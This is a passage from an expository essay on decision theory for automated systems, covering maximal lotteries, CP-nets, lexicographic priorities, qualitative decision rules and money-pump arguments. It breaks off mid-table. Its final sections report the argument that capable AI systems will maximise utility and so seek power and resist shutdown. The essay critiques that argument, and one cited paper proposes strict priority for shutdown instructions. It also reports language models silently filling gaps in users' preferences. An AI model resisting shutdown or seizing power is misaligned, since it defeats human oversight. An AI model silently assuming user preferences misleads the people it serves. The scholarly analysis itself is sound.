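An agent that prefers whichever option wins in rock, paper, scissors has φ(rock, scissors), φ(scissors, paper) and φ(paper, rock) all equal to 1. No single option is maximal, because each loses to another. But no lottery is preferred to the one that gives each option a one-third chance. Against rock, this lottery wins when it draws paper and loses when it draws scissors, so its average score is zero. Its average is also zero against paper and scissors, and therefore against every lottery over the three options.

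For any finite set of options and any skew-symmetric scores, at least one lottery, called a maximal lottery, has no other lottery preferred to it. The proof uses a game in which one player chooses an option x, the other chooses an option y, and the second pays the first φ(x, y). By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the first player has a randomised strategy that guarantees an expected payment of at least the value of the game. The game is the same for both players, so its value must be zero. The strategy is therefore a lottery p for which φ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every lottery q.

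The probabilities can be unequal. If rock's victory over scissors counts for 2 and the other two victories count for 1 each, the maximal lottery gives rock a probability of a quarter, paper a half and scissors a quarter. Making rock's victory larger raises paper's probability, because paper beats rock and so offsets rock's larger advantage over scissors.

Fishburn's theory does not require independence or transitivity. The agent above prefers rock to scissors, but its preference reverses when each is replaced with an even chance of itself or paper. Comparing the two lotteries gives four equally likely pairs: rock against scissors (+1), rock against paper (−1), paper against scissors (−1), and paper against paper (0). The average is −1/4, so the agent prefers the lottery with scissors. Independence holds in general only when φ(x, z) = φ(x, y) + φ(y, z) for all options, in which case the scores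 are differences in ordinary utility.

The main advantage of maximal lotteries for an automated system is that it can always find an answer, even when the comparisons form a cycle, and compute it efficiently by linear programming. If one option beats all the others, the maximal lottery picks it every time. If flats A, B and C form a cycle, with each majority scored as 1, it picks each flat a third of the time. Unlike a uniform draw, it isn't distorted by duplicates, so if a website lists flat C twice, C's total chance is still a third. Nishimura and Ok's scheme permits any flat in the cycle but doesn't set the probability of each. Nash policies for language models apply the same idea as maximal lotteries to the choice between possible answers.

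The system needs a strength for each preference, or else it must treat all preferences as equally strong. It also can't distinguish a gap from a tie, since both score zero. If a veto turns every pair of flats into a gap, every lottery is maximal and the scores don't narrow the choice.

The result also applies only before the draw. Suppose the system draws flat A. The person prefers C to A, so if the system reconsiders, it will have reason to switch to C, then to B, and then back to A. To benefit from the lottery, it has to keep the flat it draws, even though the person prefers another flat that is still available.

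## Qualitative preferences: priorities and conditional rules without numbers

Maximal lotteries and expected utilities both depend on numbers that people often can't supply. A qualitative model uses only orderings, such as which of two soups someone prefers, which of two goals takes priority, or which of two events is more likely. It doesn't specify how large the differences are.

### Preferences with other things equal

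When the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson was choosing a living-room table with his wife, he said that "a round table is better than a square one". He meant that a round table is better than a square one of much the same height, wood and price, not that every round table is better than every square one. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* preference, from the Latin for "other things equal".

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011; first appeared in 2004) builds a model from such statements. In a conditional preference network, or CP-net, each option is a list of features. For each feature, the person says which other features (its parents) affect their preference about it, then ranks the feature's values for every combination of the parents' values. The statements form a graph, with arrows from parents to the features they affect.

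One of their examples is a dinner with three features:

- Main course: the diner prefers meat to fish.
- Soup: the diner prefers fish soup if the main course is meat, and vegetable soup if it is fish.
- Wine: the diner prefers white with fish soup, and red with vegetable soup.

These statements contain only five rankings, but they settle 27 of the 28 pairs among the eight possible dinners.

| Place | Main course | Soup | Wine |
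|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meat | Fish | White |
| 2 | Meat | Fish | Red |
| 3 | Meat | Vegetable | Red |
| 4 or 5 | Meat | Vegetable | White |
| 4 or 5 | Fish | Vegetable | Red |
| 6 | Fish | Vegetable | White |
| 7 | Fish | Fish | White |
| 8 | Fish | Fish | Red |

A program can prove that one dinner is better than another by changing one feature at a time, always to a value the diner prefers given the rest of the meal. To show that a dinner of meat, fish soup and red wine is better than one of fish, fish soup and white wine, it starts with the second dinner and changes the fish soup to vegetable soup (better with fish), the white wine to red (better with vegetable soup), the fish to meat, and finally the vegetable soup back to fish soup (better with meat).

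Boutilier and colleagues prove that if the arrows form no loops, such a chain exists exactly when every complete ranking that fits the statements puts the two options in the same order. A CP-net therefore compactly describes a set of rankings and ranks a pair only when they all agree on it, much as a multi-utility representation does.

The program can easily find the best dinner by following the arrows and choosing the best value for each feature given those already set. This yields meat, then fish soup, then white wine. With a hundred features that have two values each, the process takes only a hundred steps, even though there are about 10³⁰ possible options. If a guest insists on fish, the program fixes that feature, then chooses vegetable soup and red wine.

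Comparing two given dinners can be much harder. The chain above changes the soup and later changes it back, although both dinners have the same soup. A step that improves the meal can also lead to a dead end. If the program starts by replacing the fish with meat, it reaches the best dinner, and no further improvement can take it to the dinner with red wine.

The difficulty of the comparison depends on the shape of the graph. When every feature has two values and at most one parent, the number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of features. When features can have several parents, the problem is NP-complete even if at most one path of arrows connects any two features, so a fast method for every such case would also give fast methods for a huge class of other hard problems. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues,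 2014) shows that if the arrows may form loops, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

Many applications can avoid this difficulty. An online shop that lists products for a customer only needs an order that never contradicts the customer's stated preferences. It doesn't need to prove that each product is better than the next. Boutilier and colleagues show how to produce such an order quickly for any network without loops.

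### Unranked dinners and contradictory statements

The two dinners that share fourth and fifth place aren't ranked against each other. Meat with vegetable soup and white wine violates the diner's preferences about soup and wine, while fish with vegetable soup and red wine violates only the preference about the main course. In a CP-net, violating a preference about a parent variable is worse than violating one about a variable that depends on it, but the diner's statements don't determine whether it is worse than violating two such preferences.

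The diner never asked for soup to take priority over wine, but this priority follows from preferring fish soup "other things equal", since the wine is one of the other things. With meat as the main course, the diner therefore ranks fish soup with red wine above vegetable soup with red wine, even though red wine suits only the vegetable soup. Someone who cares more about matching the wine than about the soup needs a different network.

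Boutilier and colleagues assume that the person has a complete ranking and that the network describes only part of it. But a diner with a preferential gap between the two dinners could make the same statements, so we can't tell from the network whether a pair is unranked because the person has such a gap or because nobody has asked about that pair.

Reasonable-looking statements can also produce a preference cycle if the features depend on each other. Suppose a diner prefers white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup, and also prefers fish soup with red wine and vegetable soup with white. Starting from fish soup and red wine, the diner would improve the meal by switching to white wine, then to vegetable soup, then to red wine, and finally back to fish soup. No ranking fits these statements. A network without loops always has at least one ranking that fits.

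Indifference can cause a contradiction even without a loop. Suppose the diner is indifferent between meat and fish, other things equal, but prefers red wine with meat and white with fish. Then meat with red is better than meat with white, which is as good as fish with white. Fish with white is better than fish with red, which is as good as meat with red, so meat with red would be better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating the main course and the wine as a single feature with four values. Another solution is to replace the indifference with a preferential gap, leaving meat and fish unranked. The preferences are then consistent, because they imply nothing about how dinners with different main courses compare.

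An early application used a doctor's CP-net to arrange the images and notes in a patient's record, and recomputed the best arrangement each time the reader opened or hid something. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses CP-nets to represent norms. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) contrasts CP-nets, which record whatever dependencies a person's preferences happen to have, with its own graphs, for which it derives the dependencies that would fit the person's beliefs about causes.

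People can now state their preferences to a language model in words and let it compare the options. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested how well four models, all since superseded, handle preferences with gaps. In one task, the models received a list of comparisons and had to say whether a chain of them connected two items. GPT-5.2 and the open-weight model OSS-120B often stopped searching too early and reported no ranking when a chain existed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave a ranking when there was none, for example by counting how many others each item beat. Adding "there is not enough information to decide" as a multiple-choice option helped Gemini but led Claude to choose that answer even when the comparisons were sufficient. A conventional program makes none of these errors on an explicit list,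 because finding a chain is a simple search.

### Strict priority

In a CP-net, a parent feature has only limited priority over the features that depend on it. Lexicographic preferences give each criterion absolute priority over the next, so the second criterion matters only when options tie exactly on the first. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

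Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes:

| Route | Chance that nobody gets hurt | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9% | 5 |
| B | 99.9% | 8 |
| C | 99.8% | 500 |

A robot that puts safety first prefers B to A, and A to C. It would still prefer A to C if C delivered a million parcels.

Lexicographic preferences form a weak order, meaning that they are complete and transitive. If the traveller from earlier gives comfort strict priority over speed, the train ranks above the plane because it is more comfortable. But lexicographic preferences violate continuity, which decision theorists also call the Archimedean axiom. Suppose the robot prefers delivering eight parcels safely to delivering five safely, and prefers either to an injury. Continuity requires some probability p at which a gamble that gives eight parcels with probability p, and an injury otherwise, is exactly as good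 as five parcels for certain. If avoiding injury has strict priority, the gamble is worse at every p below 1 and better when p equals 1, so no such p exists.

The mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out in 1954 what remains of expected utility without the continuity axiom. With finitely many outcomes, an agent that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence gives each outcome a list of utilities, averages each entry over a gamble's possible outcomes, and compares the averages in order of priority. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) add a condition called Safety First, under which any chance of disaster makes a gamble worse than every safe one. They prove that two utilities are enough if continuity still holds among the safe outcomes. The agent in effect compares gambles first by the chance of avoiding disaster, then by the expected reward if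 no disaster occurs.

Debreu's argument that no single utility function can represent such preferences works only if the first criterion varies continuously. If the robot causes a whole number of injuries and never delivers more than 999 parcels, the score "parcels minus 1,000 times injuries" ranks the outcomes correctly. But probabilities vary continuously, so Debreu's argument still applies to the robot's gambles. A robot that maximised the expected score would treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury as equivalent to losing a tenth of a parcel, and would accept that risk to deliver one more parcel.

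A system can plan with lexicographic preferences much as it would with a single reward. In each situation, it keeps the actions that are best for the first objective and uses the second to choose among them. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with ordinary discounting, some policy is best from every starting point without randomising. Neither property is guaranteed if the designer instead maximises reward subject to a limit on expected risk.

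In practice, learned estimates of safety almost never tie exactly, so the second objective would hardly ever matter. One remedy is to ignore small differences on the first objective. Doing this for each pair of options separately can produce a cycle, as it did for Tversky's employer, who ignored small differences in IQ. Keeping every option that is close to the best on the menu avoids the cycle, but then the choice can depend on options that are not chosen. Suppose the employer shortlists everyone within 3 points of the highest score and hires the most experienced. If the scores are 120, 123 and 126, and candidates with lower scores have more experience, the employer hires the candidate with 123. If the candidate with 126 withdraws, the job goes to the one with 120.

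### When the top priority absorbs everything

The main objection to strict priorities is that almost any action has some chance of affecting the top priority. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives the example of a donor who values artistic masterpieces above any amount of poverty relief. Training anyone as an artist has a tiny chance of producing a masterpiece, so the donor should never give anything to the poor. If the donor applies the priority only when a masterpiece is certain, it will never apply.

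The usual compromise is a threshold. Suppose the donor gives masterpieces priority only when the chance of one is at least 10 per cent. Two artists each need $10,000, and each has an independent 8 per cent chance of producing a masterpiece. Neither gift reaches the threshold on its own, so the money should go to the poor. But together the gifts have a 15 per cent chance of producing at least one masterpiece, so the donor should support both artists. If the threshold applies to a prohibition instead, two acts that are each permissible can be forbidden as a pair.

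An automated system could apply the threshold to its whole plan instead of to single acts. This removes the inconsistency within a plan, but the designer then has to decide where one plan ends and the next begins. Also, if a thousand copies of the system each stay below the threshold, their combined effect could still exceed it.

*How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) separates this problem from an easier one. Suppose a doctor can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs, whose chances of killing the patient are 20 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.000001 per cent. If death has infinite negative utility, all three drugs have the same expected utility, and the doctor may choose any of them. Lists of utilities avoid this absurd result, because the doctor compares the chances of death first and chooses the safest drug. But they still forbid a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend,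 since driving might kill someone.

Smith proposes ignoring risks that are small enough, following Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020). If the threshold is a probability, the result depends on how finely we describe the risks. A 1 per cent chance of death can be divided into a thousand more specific ways of dying, with an average chance of 1 in 100,000 each, and we might ignore every one of them. Smith therefore measures a risk by how abnormal the event would be, not by its probability.

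Treating an event as only as abnormal as its most normal version solves both problems with thresholds. At least one of the specific ways of dying is as normal as death itself, so an agent cannot ignore the risk of death by splitting it up. And if two possible disasters are each abnormal enough to ignore, so is the possibility that one or the other occurs. But for the same reason, repetition makes no difference. An agent that ignores a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster once may ignore it 5,000 times, when the chance of at least one disaster is over 99 per cent. That seems to me too serious a drawback for a system that acts many times a day. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson have raised three other objections, and Smith has suggested modifications in reply.

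### Priorities in current systems

Designers use strict priorities mainly because weights are hard to set. *LPPG-RL* (2025), a reinforcement learning method, looks for policy changes that respect every higher-priority objective. The paper argues that a weighted sum would need extreme weights and still wouldn't guarantee the priority. *LexiSafe* (2026) learns from recorded data and reduces each safety cost in order of priority before improving the reward. In tests with separate costs for crashes and speed, it satisfied the limit on whichever cost was ranked first. Raising the weight on crashes in a standard weighted method did not reliably reduce violations. The LexiSafe tests count a policy as safe once its cost falls below 1, so they too rely on a threshold.

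A system can call some criteria primary without consistently giving them priority. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write research ideas and scores each idea on nine yes-or-no criteria, five of which are primary. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number it meets out of all nine. An idea that meets all five primary criteria therefore earns 5, while one that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria earns 7. Giving five points for each primary criterion and one for each secondary criterion would rank individual ideas in the intended order, but training on average reward would still trade primary criteria against secondary ones.

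A priority order is usually easier to state than weights, but people may not have a complete one. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) optimises four properties of explanations for a model's decisions. Only two of them had a natural order, so the researchers ran their experiments with two different orders. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving strict priority to shutdown instructions.

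Language models also apply strict priorities that nobody gave them. If someone ranks four items w, x, y and z from best to worst, the ranking doesn't show whether they prefer w and z together to x and y together. Hosseini and colleagues found that all four models they tested almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even against a bundle of 20 items, and rarely said that they were making an assumption. An assistant that does this fills a gap in its user's preferences without telling them.

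### Choosing the act that is more likely to do better

A robot with lexicographic preferences still needs numerical probabilities, but someone may be able to say only which outcomes are better and which events are more likely. In *Decision-making Under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (2013, first presented in 1997), Didier Dubois, Hélène Fargier and Henri Prade study the rule they say comes to mind first in this situation. It ranks act f at least as high as act g if "f does at least as well as g" is at least as likely as "g does at least as well as f".

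A rule that picks whichever option is more likely to turn out better ignores the size of the differences, as majority rule does. A driver who follows it and finds a seat belt slightly uncomfortable will not wear one, because going without is better whenever there is no crash, and a crash is less likely than no crash.

The rule can also produce cycles, as majority voting does. The red, green and blue tickets from the discussion of regret pay (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) in three equally likely states. The rule ranks red above green, green above blue and blue above red. If the states instead have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the first state is more likely than the other two combined, so the rule ranks red first, green second and blue third.

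In *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, Fargier and Perny (2013, originally 1999) prove that only a structure like this can make the rule's strict preferences transitive. Their key assumption is that the preference between two acts depends only on which act does better in each state. They also assume that at least three outcomes differ in value and that their ranking is the same in every state.

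The tickets show why these assumptions are restrictive. Suppose an act is preferred whenever it does better in both states 1 and 2, or in both states 1 and 3. Then the agent prefers red to green and green to blue, so by transitivity it must prefer red to blue. But red does better than blue only in state 1, so doing better in state 1 alone must be enough. In general, if doing better throughout either of two events is enough, so is doing better throughout their overlap. Repeating this step leads to a smallest event that is still enough, which Fargier and Perny call the predominant event.

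An act that does better throughout the predominant event is preferred, whatever happens outside it. If two acts each do better in some part of the event, the agent has no strict preference between them. When all states are equally likely, the predominant event contains all of them, so an act that does better in 99 states out of 100 is not preferred to one that does better in the remaining state. If the agent's preferences must also be complete and fully transitive, each state that matters must be more likely than all less likely states combined. The agent then compares two acts in the most likely state and moves to the next most likely only to break a tie, which is lexicographic priority again.

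Dubois, Fargier and Perny (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*, add two conditions. Unanimity requires, roughly, that the agent prefer an act that is never worse and sometimes better, and anonymity that it treat equally plausible states alike. They show that likelihood must then be a necessity measure, which ranks events by how surprising it would be if they failed to happen. An event's failure is as surprising as the least surprising way it could come about, as with abnormality in the reply to the problem of risk. Ordinary probabilities don't follow this rule, because many unlikely possibilities can add up to a likely one. *Qualitative decision theory*, a related 2002 paper, notes that this way of ranking events is common in nonmonotonic reasoning, where a program draws conclusions from rules that have exceptions.

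A program can apply the transitive version of the rule quickly. It finds the most plausible states in which the two acts differ, and ranks one act above the other if it does better in all of them. If each act does better in some of these states, the program ranks neither above the other. Dubois and Fargier (2003) concede in *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty* that qualitative criteria tend either to leave too many acts unranked, to take too many risks by focusing on the most plausible states, or to make distinctions that are too coarse.

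Fargier and Perny looked for ways to weaken their assumptions. Letting the ranking of outcomes vary between states doesn't help. Ruling out cycles without requiring full transitivity gives some state an absolute veto. The most promising change is to compare each act with a target as well as with its rival. The agent ranks f at least as high as g if, for every target, f is at least as likely as g to reach it. This rule is stochastic dominance with an ordering of events in place of probabilities. It is transitive but not complete. It makes the three tickets equally good but leaves the driver's options unranked, because driving without a belt is more likely to give a comfortable journey, while wearing one is more likely to prevent serious injury.

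## Whether gaps and cycles expose an agent to sure loss

Several of the rules described so far leave options unranked, and a few rank them in a cycle. Critics object that a dealer could exploit an agent with such preferences through a series of swaps that philosophers call a money pump. The agent's preferences would permit each swap, but the whole series would leave it worse off than if it had refused them all. Some AI safety researchers have used money pumps to argue that any sufficiently capable system will end up maximising a single utility function.

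### The pump against cycles

The traveller with the preference cycle prefers the train to the plane, the plane to the bus, and the bus to the train. The traveller holds a train ticket. A dealer offers a bus ticket in exchange for the train ticket and €1, then a plane ticket for the bus ticket and €1, and finally the original train ticket for the plane ticket and €1. The traveller accepts each offer and ends up with the same ticket and €3 less, and the dealer can then start again.

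The argument that such preferences are irrational has four premises:

1. The agent's preferences form a cycle and stay the same throughout.
2. If the agent prefers x to y, it would pay at least some small amount to have x instead of y.
3. The agent accepts every offer to swap what it holds for something it prefers.
4. If an agent's preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free, those preferences are irrational.

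The first three premises imply only that a dealer can exploit the agent. The fourth is needed to conclude that the agent is irrational. Premise 2 rules out an agent that avoids exploitation by never paying for anything, and it is plausible if the payments can be very small. Most early criticism was about premise 3.

### Agents that see the offers coming

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a person who sees where the offers are leading will stop trading. If the traveller loses money only because the dealer knows more, the loss is evidence of ignorance, not of a flaw in the traveller's preferences. For the test to be fair, the agent must therefore know all the offers in advance.

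An agent with this information can use backward induction, which means predicting its choice at the last offer, using that to decide about the offer before, and so on back to the first. At the third offer, the traveller would swap the plane ticket for the train ticket. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave them with the train at a total cost of €3, while refusing it would leave them with the bus at a cost of €1. The traveller prefers the bus, so they accept the first offer, refuse the second, and end up with something they prefer to what they had.

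Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, defeats this defence with a persistent dealer, who makes exactly three offers. If the traveller refuses one, the next offer is the same again. The traveller would accept the last offer whatever ticket they held, because nothing comes after it. Refusing an earlier offer therefore only means making one swap fewer. At the first offer, the traveller is in effect choosing between three swaps, which lead to the train for €3, and two swaps, which lead to the plane for €2. They prefer the train, so they make all three swaps even though they know how the series will end.

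This argument requires the traveller to trust their future rationality even after making an irrational choice. Rabinowicz thought his three-offer pump was too short for this to matter, but Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), found a mistake in this reasoning. A traveller who has refused the first offer has broken the rule of backward induction, so they may doubt that they will follow it at the third. What they should do at the second offer depends on what they expect to do at the third.

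Dougherty's own money pump works without backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she has a pint of each. A seller offers her a pint of strawberry for her vanilla and some money, then a pint of chocolate for a pint of strawberry, then a pint of vanilla for a pint of chocolate. Each trade gets her a flavour she prefers to the one she gives up, whatever she does about the other two offers, so she accepts all three. She ends up with a pint of each flavour, as she did at the start, but with less money.

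Dougherty points out two limits to this argument. It applies only if Jones's preference between two flavours doesn't depend on how much ice cream she already has, so it would not apply to someone whose preferences formed a cycle for single pints but not for larger amounts. It also applies only if her choices don't affect one another. If refusing the first offer would cause her to refuse the others too, she should compare refusing all three with accepting all three, and refuse.

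Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, presents a pump, which he and Rabinowicz developed, that avoids these limits by asking for the money first. The traveller again holds a train ticket. The dealer makes up to three offers and stops as soon as the traveller accepts one:

1. Pay €1 and keep the train ticket.
2. Swap the train ticket for a plane ticket.
3. Swap the train ticket for a bus ticket.

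At the third offer, the traveller would take the bus. At the second offer, they are therefore choosing between the plane and the bus, and would take the plane. At the first offer, they are choosing between the train for €1 and the plane, so they pay €1 to keep the train ticket, which they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

Accepting any offer ends the series, so Gustafsson doesn't have to assume anything about how the traveller would behave after a mistake. Suppose the traveller could reach the third offer without making a mistake. They would then take the bus, so refusing the plane at the second offer was a mistake after all. By similar reasoning, they could not reach the second offer without a mistake either.

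The dealer can raise the price by adding earlier offers. The traveller would rather have the bus for €2 than the train for €1, the plane for €3 than the bus for €2, and the train for €4 than the plane for €3. If the dealer makes these offers first, in reverse order, the traveller pays €4 straight away. Gustafsson describes a version in which the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

The argument therefore no longer needs premise 3. An agent with cyclic preferences can lose money even if it correctly predicts all its later choices, as long as it makes each choice according to its preferences at the time.

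### From exploitable to irrational

Rabinowicz accepts that a dealer can exploit agents with cyclic preferences, but he doubts premise 4. He compares such an agent to a married couple who share their property but make decisions separately. Suppose the wife prefers the bus to the train and the train to the plane, while the husband prefers the plane to the bus. A dealer can get the wife to pay to swap their train ticket for a bus ticket, the husband to pay to swap the bus ticket for a plane ticket, and the wife to pay to swap the plane ticket for the original train ticket. Neither spouse is irrational, but they have paid three times and still have the ticket they started with. Rabinowicz thinks that a person who can't control their later choices may be in a similar position.

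The comparison is imperfect because the couple disagree, while the traveller has the same preferences at every step. Gustafsson argues that someone whose preferences never change should be able to coordinate with their later selves, and that if they can't, their cyclic preferences are the reason.

Another objection is that money pumps prove too much, because some infinite series of offers seem to exploit even someone with ordinary preferences. Suppose a dealer keeps offering you more money and lets you leave with it whenever you refuse an offer. If you never refuse, you must return everything and pay a penalty. Accepting each offer looks sensible, but accepting them all leaves you worse off than when you started. Gustafsson replies that if you expected to accept every later offer, you should refuse the first, so rationality can't require you to accept them all.

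An agent could also avoid the pump by resolute choice, which means making a plan and keeping to it. A traveller who resolves to refuse all three of Gustafsson's offers keeps the train ticket and pays nothing. But at the third offer they must refuse the bus, even though they prefer it to the train and the choice no longer affects anything else. Gustafsson considers this irrational. If making the plan changes the traveller's preferences so that they no longer want the bus, they avoid the pump by giving up their cyclic preferences, which the argument was meant to show they should do.

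A resolute agent also needs some outcome to aim for. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still choose rationally from the whole set of options, and vicious if it can't. A cycle is benign if the agent can choose from it by maximal lottery, and the agent can't be exploited as long as it keeps the option it draws.

Rabinowicz suggests that agents should consider only plans they expect to follow. Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, proposes a way to find such plans for people who have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. These people can also end up with a plan that does worse than another whatever happens. An analyst first lists plans that don't have this defect. The person then works backwards from the last decisions, rejecting any plan that would at some point leave them worse off by more than a fixed amount than the best listed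 way of continuing, and chooses the best plan that remains. If that amount is small, there may be no plan left. For software, the designer can set the amount.

### Two pumps against gaps

Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between A and B that remains after small changes to either. Let A− be a slightly worse version of A and A+ a slightly better one. If A is a train ticket and B a plane ticket, A− might be the same train ticket for €5 more and A+ the same train ticket for €5 less.

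In the first pump, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, the agent may swap A for B and then B for A−:

```
Agent holds A
├── keep A ................. ends with A
└── swap A for B
    ├── keep B ............. ends with B
    └── swap B for A− ...... ends with A−
```

In the second pump, the agent may refuse to swap A for B and so never reach A+:

```
Agent holds A
├── keep A ................. ends with A
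└── swap A for B
    ├── keep B ............. ends with B
    └── swap B for A+ ...... ends with A+
```

Whether the agent loses anything depends on how it chooses when it has no preference. Here are four possible rules:

- **Choose freely:** take either option at each step unless you prefer the other.
- **Swap only for something preferred:** otherwise, keep what you have.
- **Never take what is worse than an option passed up:** otherwise, choose freely.
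- **Resolute choice:** at the start, pick an outcome to which you prefer no other in the tree, then make whatever swaps lead to it.

| Rule | Possible results of the first pump | Possible results of the second pump |
|---|---|---|
| Choose freely | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Swap only for something preferred | A | A |
| Never take what is worse than an option passed up | A or B | A, B or A+ |
| Resolute choice | A or B | B or A+ |

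An agent that chooses freely can do badly in both pumps. It may end up with A− when it could have kept A, or with A when it could have had A+.

An agent that swaps only for something it prefers is safe in the first pump but never gets A+ in the second. Looking ahead doesn't help, because the agent can predict that it would refuse to swap B for A+. It therefore expects the first swap to leave it with B, which it does not prefer to A.

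The third rule prevents a loss in the first pump but not in the second, because an agent that keeps A at the first step has not yet passed up A+. The agent can avoid the second loss by also looking ahead and rejecting any step if an alternative might turn out better and could not turn out worse. It must then swap A for B in the second pump, because the swap might lead to A+ and the only other possible result, B, is not worse than A.

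Resolute choice avoids the loss in both pumps, and it is easier to defend here than for cycles. The traveller with cyclic preferences had to refuse a bus ticket they wanted. In these pumps, a resolute agent never has to act against a preference, because it has no preference between B and A− or between B and A+.

These two pumps therefore support a weaker conclusion than the pumps against cycles. They show that an agent with gaps may lose out if it chooses carelessly, but its preferences never require the choices that lead to the loss.

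### Whether earlier offers should matter

Gustafsson does not think rationality requires the third rule. He argues that whether a choice is rational can depend only on what the agent can still get. When the agent holds B and is offered A−, it can no longer get A, so the loss of A is a sunk cost. The agent has no preference between B and A−, so taking A− is not a mistake. But an agent that gives up A and ends up with A− must have made a mistake somewhere, so the mistake was giving up A. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so swapping A for B was a mistake even if the agent then keeps B.

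On this view, a rational agent takes precautions. It doesn't give up A if it might end up with A− and can't end up with anything it prefers to A. This is enough to avoid a loss in the first pump, so Gustafsson built a longer one to exploit agents that take precautions. Suppose a traveller has a gap between the train and the plane, and price differences of €1 or €2 don't close it. The traveller holds a train ticket, and the dealer makes up to four offers, stopping when the traveller accepts one:

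1. Pay €1 and keep the train ticket.
2. Pay €2 and keep the train ticket.
3. Swap the train ticket for a plane ticket at no charge.
4. Swap the train ticket for a plane ticket and pay €1.

We can again work backwards:

- At the fourth offer, the traveller has no preference and might do either.
- At the third, refusing might lead to the plane for €1, which is worse than the plane at no charge, and can't lead to anything the traveller prefers to the plane. They would therefore accept.
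- At the second, they are choosing between the train for €2 and the plane, so they might do either.
- At the first, refusing might lead to the train for €2, which is worse than the train for €1, and can't lead to anything they prefer to the train for €1. They therefore pay.

Unlike the two short pumps, this one makes the traveller pay for a ticket they could have kept for free. But it works only if the traveller ignores the offers they have already refused. Suppose they never take anything worse than an option they passed up. After refusing the plane at no charge, they won't pay €1 for it, so at the fourth offer they keep the train. After refusing to pay €1 for the train, they won't pay €2 for it either. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to either the train or the plane at no charge, and the traveller has no reason to pay.

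Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required agents to stick to their plans whenever they have no preference for departing from them, but he sees no reason why it should. The traveller's only reason for not planning to pay €1 for the plane was that they could get it for free, which is no longer possible by the fourth offer.

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) defends the policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. Thornley points out that philosophers use money pumps to argue that rationality requires complete preferences, while AI safety researchers use them to argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. By following this policy, a system with gaps in its preferences avoids sure loss, even if rationality does not require the policy.

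Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it uses backward induction. Such an agent continues only if at least one later outcome is not worse than anything it would pass up. Suppose the policy then made the agent choose C even though it preferred B. The policy must have ruled out B because B is worse than an option the agent passed up earlier. By transitivity, C is also worse than that option. If B and C are the only outcomes left, the agent would therefore not have continued.

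Gustafsson may be right that people have no reason to care about offers that are no longer available. But a designer can build a system that takes them into account, whether or not rationality requires it to. The main practical difficulty is that the system needs a record of what it has refused. A booking agent that keeps no memory between sessions could swap a train ticket for a plane ticket on Monday, then swap that for a more expensive ticket on the original train on Tuesday.

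### Do capable AI systems have to maximise utility?

The AI version of the argument, which its supporters usually call a coherence argument, has two premises:

1. Theorems prove that an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy unless its behaviour maximises expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
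2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.

Supporters conclude from these premises that such systems will maximise expected utility. Many argue that the systems will therefore probably seek power and resist shutdown.

Thornley argues that no theorem supports the first premise. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show which preferences a utility function can represent, and they are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can be led into a sure loss, but they concern its beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who overlooked completeness when he tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities.

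Gustafsson's money pumps are the most careful attempt to fill this hole, but they are arguments with disputable premises, not theorems. His case for transitivity also assumes completeness, and his cases for independence and continuity assume both. If an agent can safely have gaps, these three arguments don't apply to it. His pump against cycles still applies because it doesn't assume completeness. The second premise therefore gives us some reason to expect capable systems to have no preference cycles, but much less reason to expect them to have no gaps.

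The AI researcher John Wentworth had reached a similar view in a 2019 post called *Why Subagents?*. He became interested in the subject after wondering what utility function the world's financial markets maximise. He argued that nobody can exploit a market of traders who each maximise their own utility, although the market as a whole need not maximise anything. He suggested treating any unexploitable system with gaps as a committee of utility maximisers that makes a trade only if every member agrees. This combines a multi-utility representation with the rule of swapping only for something preferred.

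### Agreements that fill gaps

Wentworth later changed his mind. He and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that a committee like this has an incentive to fill its gaps. They imagine having to agree on a pizza, with these utilities:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
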